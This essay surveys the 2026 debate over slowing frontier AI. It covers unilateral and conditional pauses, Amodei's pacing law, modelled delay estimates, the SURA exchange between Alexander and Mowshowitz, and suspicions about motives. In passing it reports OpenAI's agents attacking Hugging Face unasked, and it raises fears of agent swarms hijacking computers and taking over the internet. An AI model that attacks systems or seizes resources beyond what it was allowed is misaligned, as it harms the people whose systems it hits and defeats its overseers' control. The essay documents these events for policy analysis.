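Threats might keep countries from racing even if they don't trust each other. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that each country should be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first by hacking it and as a last resort with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they can't tell whether it would be safer than a race. A missile strike on a data centre could start a nuclear war, especially if the attacker was wrong about what was inside. Sabotage also can't destroy a better algorithm once people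 know it.

Aschenbrenner's own plan ends with an agreement. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits of superintelligence, in return for limits on dangerous technology. Like the AI Futures Project and other supporters of an earlier deal, he would therefore need a way to check that China was complying. Waiting until the United States is clearly ahead would improve its bargaining position, but the country would first have to get through the period when, by his account, its rivals would have the strongest reasons to attack.

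## Stopping alone or only together

Until Washington and Beijing agree on a deal, every frontier company has to decide what to do while its rivals keep going. People took four positions on this in 2026:

- Stop whatever others do. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US comes close to this. She told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.
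- Stop if others do. In March, campaigners planned a protest to ask each company to promise that it would stop if every other AI company in the world agreed to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already informally accepted something like this in principle, and Anthropic had shown interest without explicitly committing itself.
- Slow down without stopping. Amodei wants this, and so do the employees of frontier companies who signed an open letter in July.
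- Continue. President Trump turned down a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Some people hold positions between these. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

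A developer that promises to stop if all the others do can keep going until they agree. In June the Tech Trenches blogger mocked an Anthropic promise to slow down on that condition as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Scott Alexander thought the campaigners' request was reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protest would mainly raise awareness.

### Slowing without stopping

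The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support pacing tools. Employees can't commit their companies to slowing down, so the letter left open whether any company would do so alone.

Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He said it doesn't mean halting training. He had changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it helped to build its own successors, and because in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

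Anthropic took only the first of his three steps on its own, by agreeing to admit outside evaluators. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The other steps need rivals or governments to act, and he noted that some kinds of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support.

On 30 November Amodei outlined a law. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks of each new model, let government agencies or licensed testers examine it, and let evaluators in. The government could block a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. During a waiting period, at first 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's own steps were its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait, which was an experimental version of this rule.

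Although Amodei opposes stopping, he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. That would be a unilateral stop, since it would depend on how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is and not on what its rivals do. The company's own leaders would make that judgement.

### How much time a waiting period buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the delays. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives results for two milestones: a system that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

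| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Each number is a median, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The top row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait. The bottom row assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force the whole time AI is rapidly speeding up its own development.

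The six-week training delay gains far less time. In the group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic put off only one training run, and its researchers could carry on with other work.

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland is considering how much later dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could cost Anthropic a lot commercially even if it doesn't postpone dangerous AI by much.

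These delays are all much shorter than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, companies would have to wait about seven months after each new model to put off the second milestone by a year. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, but a longer wait gives companies more reason to resist the law or get around it. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research.

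A short delay is worth more if little time is left. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Daniel Kokotajlo then made 2027 his baseline for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thought people had changed their forecasts too much. If the new forecasts were right and full automation was only a year away, a two-month delay would give alignment researchers a sixth more time.

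### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander had defended working alongside the AI companies in 2022. In "Against SURA", published in autumn 2026, he argued that too many people now wanted developers to stop without planning for what would happen next. SURA is his abbreviation of "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz, who wrote a long reply, quotes the three claims that Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters:

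- An AI company that takes alignment seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it.
- Employees who take alignment seriously should quit these companies, even if they do alignment work and think their employer is better than its competitors.
- A country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to keep racing.

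Alexander sorts the alternatives into Plan A, working for a global pause, and Plan C, making the best of a world without one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes Plan C. In his summary of it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the careful companies first race to build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

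Alexander prefers Plan A but thinks it probably won't happen, so he sees a good chance that if humanity survives, Plan C will be the reason. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to check that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs leading companies that care about alignment. If those companies stop, or the employees who care most leave, someone less careful will have the lead when it matters. Alexander therefore wants people to work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He thinks SURA sacrifices Plan C and doubts that it even helps Plan A.

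Mowshowitz accepts that people need to prepare in case Plan A fails, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it completely. But he doubts that somewhat more people stopping or resigning would damage it, and he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans. He denies Alexander's claim that rationalists and effective altruists have a consensus in favour of SURA, and says that even a weak form of it is a minority view.

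The distinction between a few people resigning and everyone resigning matters, but it has the same weakness as the argument from replaceability, because every worried employee can reason that one more resignation won't hurt Plan C.

The less likely Plan C is to work, the more SURA can damage it and still be worthwhile. To use invented numbers, suppose that SURA raises the chance of a global pause from 10% to 15%, and that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving if there is a pause. If Plan C offers a 75% chance of survival, SURA does more harm than good once it lowers that chance by about 1.2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.20 ÷ 0.85). If Plan C offers only a 10% chance, SURA is worthwhile until it lowers that chance by 5 points, or half. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will therefore probably disagree about SURA too.

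### Whether a few months would be enough

Alexander puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka that Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander said a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. He reasoned that a world with such a plan would be much better than the one he expects, so the risk should be a little less than half as high.

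Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. The actual lead may be shorter. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei, and the gaps between American companies are smaller. To get that much time, the leading American companies would probably have to pause together. Plan C therefore also depends partly on coordination, though among fewer parties than Plan A. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree.

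Alexander is hopeful partly because he thinks AI models pick up virtue by learning to imitate people. Mowshowitz calls this "at best highly misleading". He says it implies that a model is virtuous after pretraining, and that developers then corrupt it by training it further with rewards for correct answers. But the two broadly agree on what success under Plan C would look like. Developers would hold today's systems in check with one imperfect method after another until AI could take over the alignment research.

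Mowshowitz thinks that could work, but he sees several ways to arrive at a 90% chance of doom. The strategy might fail even if companies carried it out well, which he doesn't expect. Even if they solved alignment, they might have no good plan for what to do with the systems. People who agree with Yudkowsky have another reason to expect doom, because they think alignment means hitting a very precise target on the first try. Mowshowitz is unsure whether they are right, but he finds it strange that Alexander found their view so hard to understand.

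After a conference that autumn, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Curve Bends You* that AI companies were terrified they couldn't keep even today's models aligned at the current speed. If so, 90% looks too high. But the conference's rules stopped him from naming the people he had spoken to, so it is hard to tell how widespread this fear is.

Habryka would also go much further than Alexander to stop other countries. He said the United States should be willing to risk war if a foreign company was working toward superintelligence. Alexander replied that this would matter only in the few cases where the American government took alignment very seriously and China didn't.

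### Whether building it is wrong in itself

Some supporters of SURA think racing to superintelligence is wrong even if it improves humanity's chances. This is a *deontological* objection: it judges the act itself and not just the results. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist, but that this kind of race does seem "rather deontologically evil". He accepts that someone might decide to race anyway if the benefits were large enough, provided they didn't pretend it was innocent.

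Alexander had compared building frontier AI with using it, since customers' money helps pay for development. Mowshowitz was appalled. A subscriber adds a tiny amount to a company's income, while a researcher spends her working life making the models more powerful. But the comparison does show that almost everyone would break a rule against contributing at all, so supporters of SURA need to say how much involvement is too much.

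Buterin objects to Plan C using a principle he learned from Alexander. In an older essay, Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks Plan C is symmetric because any group that believes in its own goodness can decide to build the dangerous thing first. He thinks the plan is, in practice, much the same as an openly nationalist demand for America to win. He has "medium confidence" in his argument.

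Alexander replied that he also wants everyone to bargain first, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one of them, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow Mexico's government, and a citizens' militia decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

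A Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger all of humanity, but a superintelligence built by a careful company might. Alexander's comparisons therefore assume that the better side could win safely, which his critics doubt. Pace's comparison assumes a government strong enough to arrest both militias. If there were one for AI, Plan A would already be possible. His story gives less guidance to a citizen who expects the government to fall whatever she does.

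### What resignations achieve

Alexander thinks it is a mistake for careful employees to quit, but Mowshowitz thinks quitting loudly "obviously works". The best evidence for Mowshowitz's view is Coxon's resignation in September 2026. At the autumn conference, Mowshowitz found employees of AI companies frightened and officials in Washington suddenly paying attention. He attributed this to Coxon, the Hugging Face attack and the events surrounding them.

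These causes are hard to separate. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation brought fears about AI safety into the mainstream, but he adds that a series of hacks by AI systems had made the problem real. Amodei published his first essay five days after Coxon resigned, but the two reasons he gave for it were the speed of progress and the Hugging Face attack. He may have had other motives, but the evidence that the resignation changed Anthropic's policy is weak. There is better evidence that it changed how the public received the essay.

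Coxon also worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost a researcher who made its models more capable. Supporters of Plan C lose more when an alignment researcher leaves. Alexander's definition of SURA makes no exception for alignment staff, and neither does Elmore, who called Joe Carlsmith a "sellout" for joining Anthropic to work on how Claude should behave. Someone could reject her view of Carlsmith and still think Coxon was right to leave.

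### A pause that ends if nobody follows

A company that stops first can start again later. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complained that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of stopping alone, and had admitted this deep into his own post. Irving proposed that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it had stopped training frontier models, and perhaps running smaller capability experiments too. It would move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If its pause didn't lead others to pause, it would resume training.

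Such a company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then tighten the definition as others joined. Irving thinks stopping alone is easier than it looks, compared with promising to stop if everyone else does. To keep that promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which he says companies tend not to do.

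The company faces the same difficulty at the end of Irving's pause, when it has to judge whether anyone has followed. A rival might, for instance, stop its largest training run but keep improving its methods. A fixed date for resuming would make the decision easier, but rivals might then just wait.

A company with a small lead could lose most of it by pausing alone. Suppose it is three months ahead and pauses for two months for a chance at a joint pause. If there is a 10% chance that rivals join and everyone stops for two years, the expected gain is 2.4 months of extra time, slightly more than the two months of lead it gave up. At 5%, the expected gain is 1.2 months. Karnofsky would expect the chance to be low, since he thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. An advantage of Irving's proposal is that the company would find out whether rivals would join, and would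 lose a limited amount by trying.

The AI Futures Project proposes something similar for a country. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it had to to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so unlike Amodei, he thinks an international deal is probably necessary.

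### Who gains from pacing

Critics outside the two movements suspect the companies want to slow down for their own benefit. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. The Tech Trenches blogger pointed out that Anthropic's October document for investors had described the training delay as a business risk, but once the shares were trading, Amodei presented it as an example of responsibility.

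Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes, so the blogger couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the essay. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost Anthropic much, but it doesn't show that Amodei announced the delay to raise the share price.

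A second complaint is that a slowdown protects whoever is already ahead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do vital safety work without giving up "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That helps persuade the leaders to take part, but a smaller competitor or a Chinese official could read it as a promise to keep them behind. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the aim was to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei does want strict controls on chip exports to China, so the accusation is partly true of his wider policy, whether or not it is true of pacing. Buterin is also uneasy about a small group in one country deciding who benefits from AI, and he sympathises with developers in China and elsewhere who let anyone download their models.

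Some details of the proposal count against a purely selfish motive. A waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because its best model would sit unused while rivals caught up. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying a federal AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. A company that wanted only to protect itself would ask for the opposite. The bill that Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, so leaving states this freedom was a concession to its critics. Mowshowitz, who had condemned that bill, agreed with Amodei about both state laws and lawsuits.

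The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, has alleged that effective altruists coordinated the push for pacing. Karnofsky's career and marriage link the movement's largest funder to Anthropic, and only five days separated Coxon's resignation from Amodei's essay. These ties and the timing make coordination easy to imagine, but they don't prove it. The people involved also disagree with one another. Coxon accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, Elmore condemns people who work there, and Lifland says that Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough. Altman and Musk, who aren't effective altruists, both endorsed pacing too.

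Alberto thinks it is irrelevant whether anyone orchestrated Coxon's resignation, because the public's concern is real either way. Coordination would matter if the campaigners had hidden who was paying them or invented the danger. It wouldn't change what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, which OpenAI has acknowledged.
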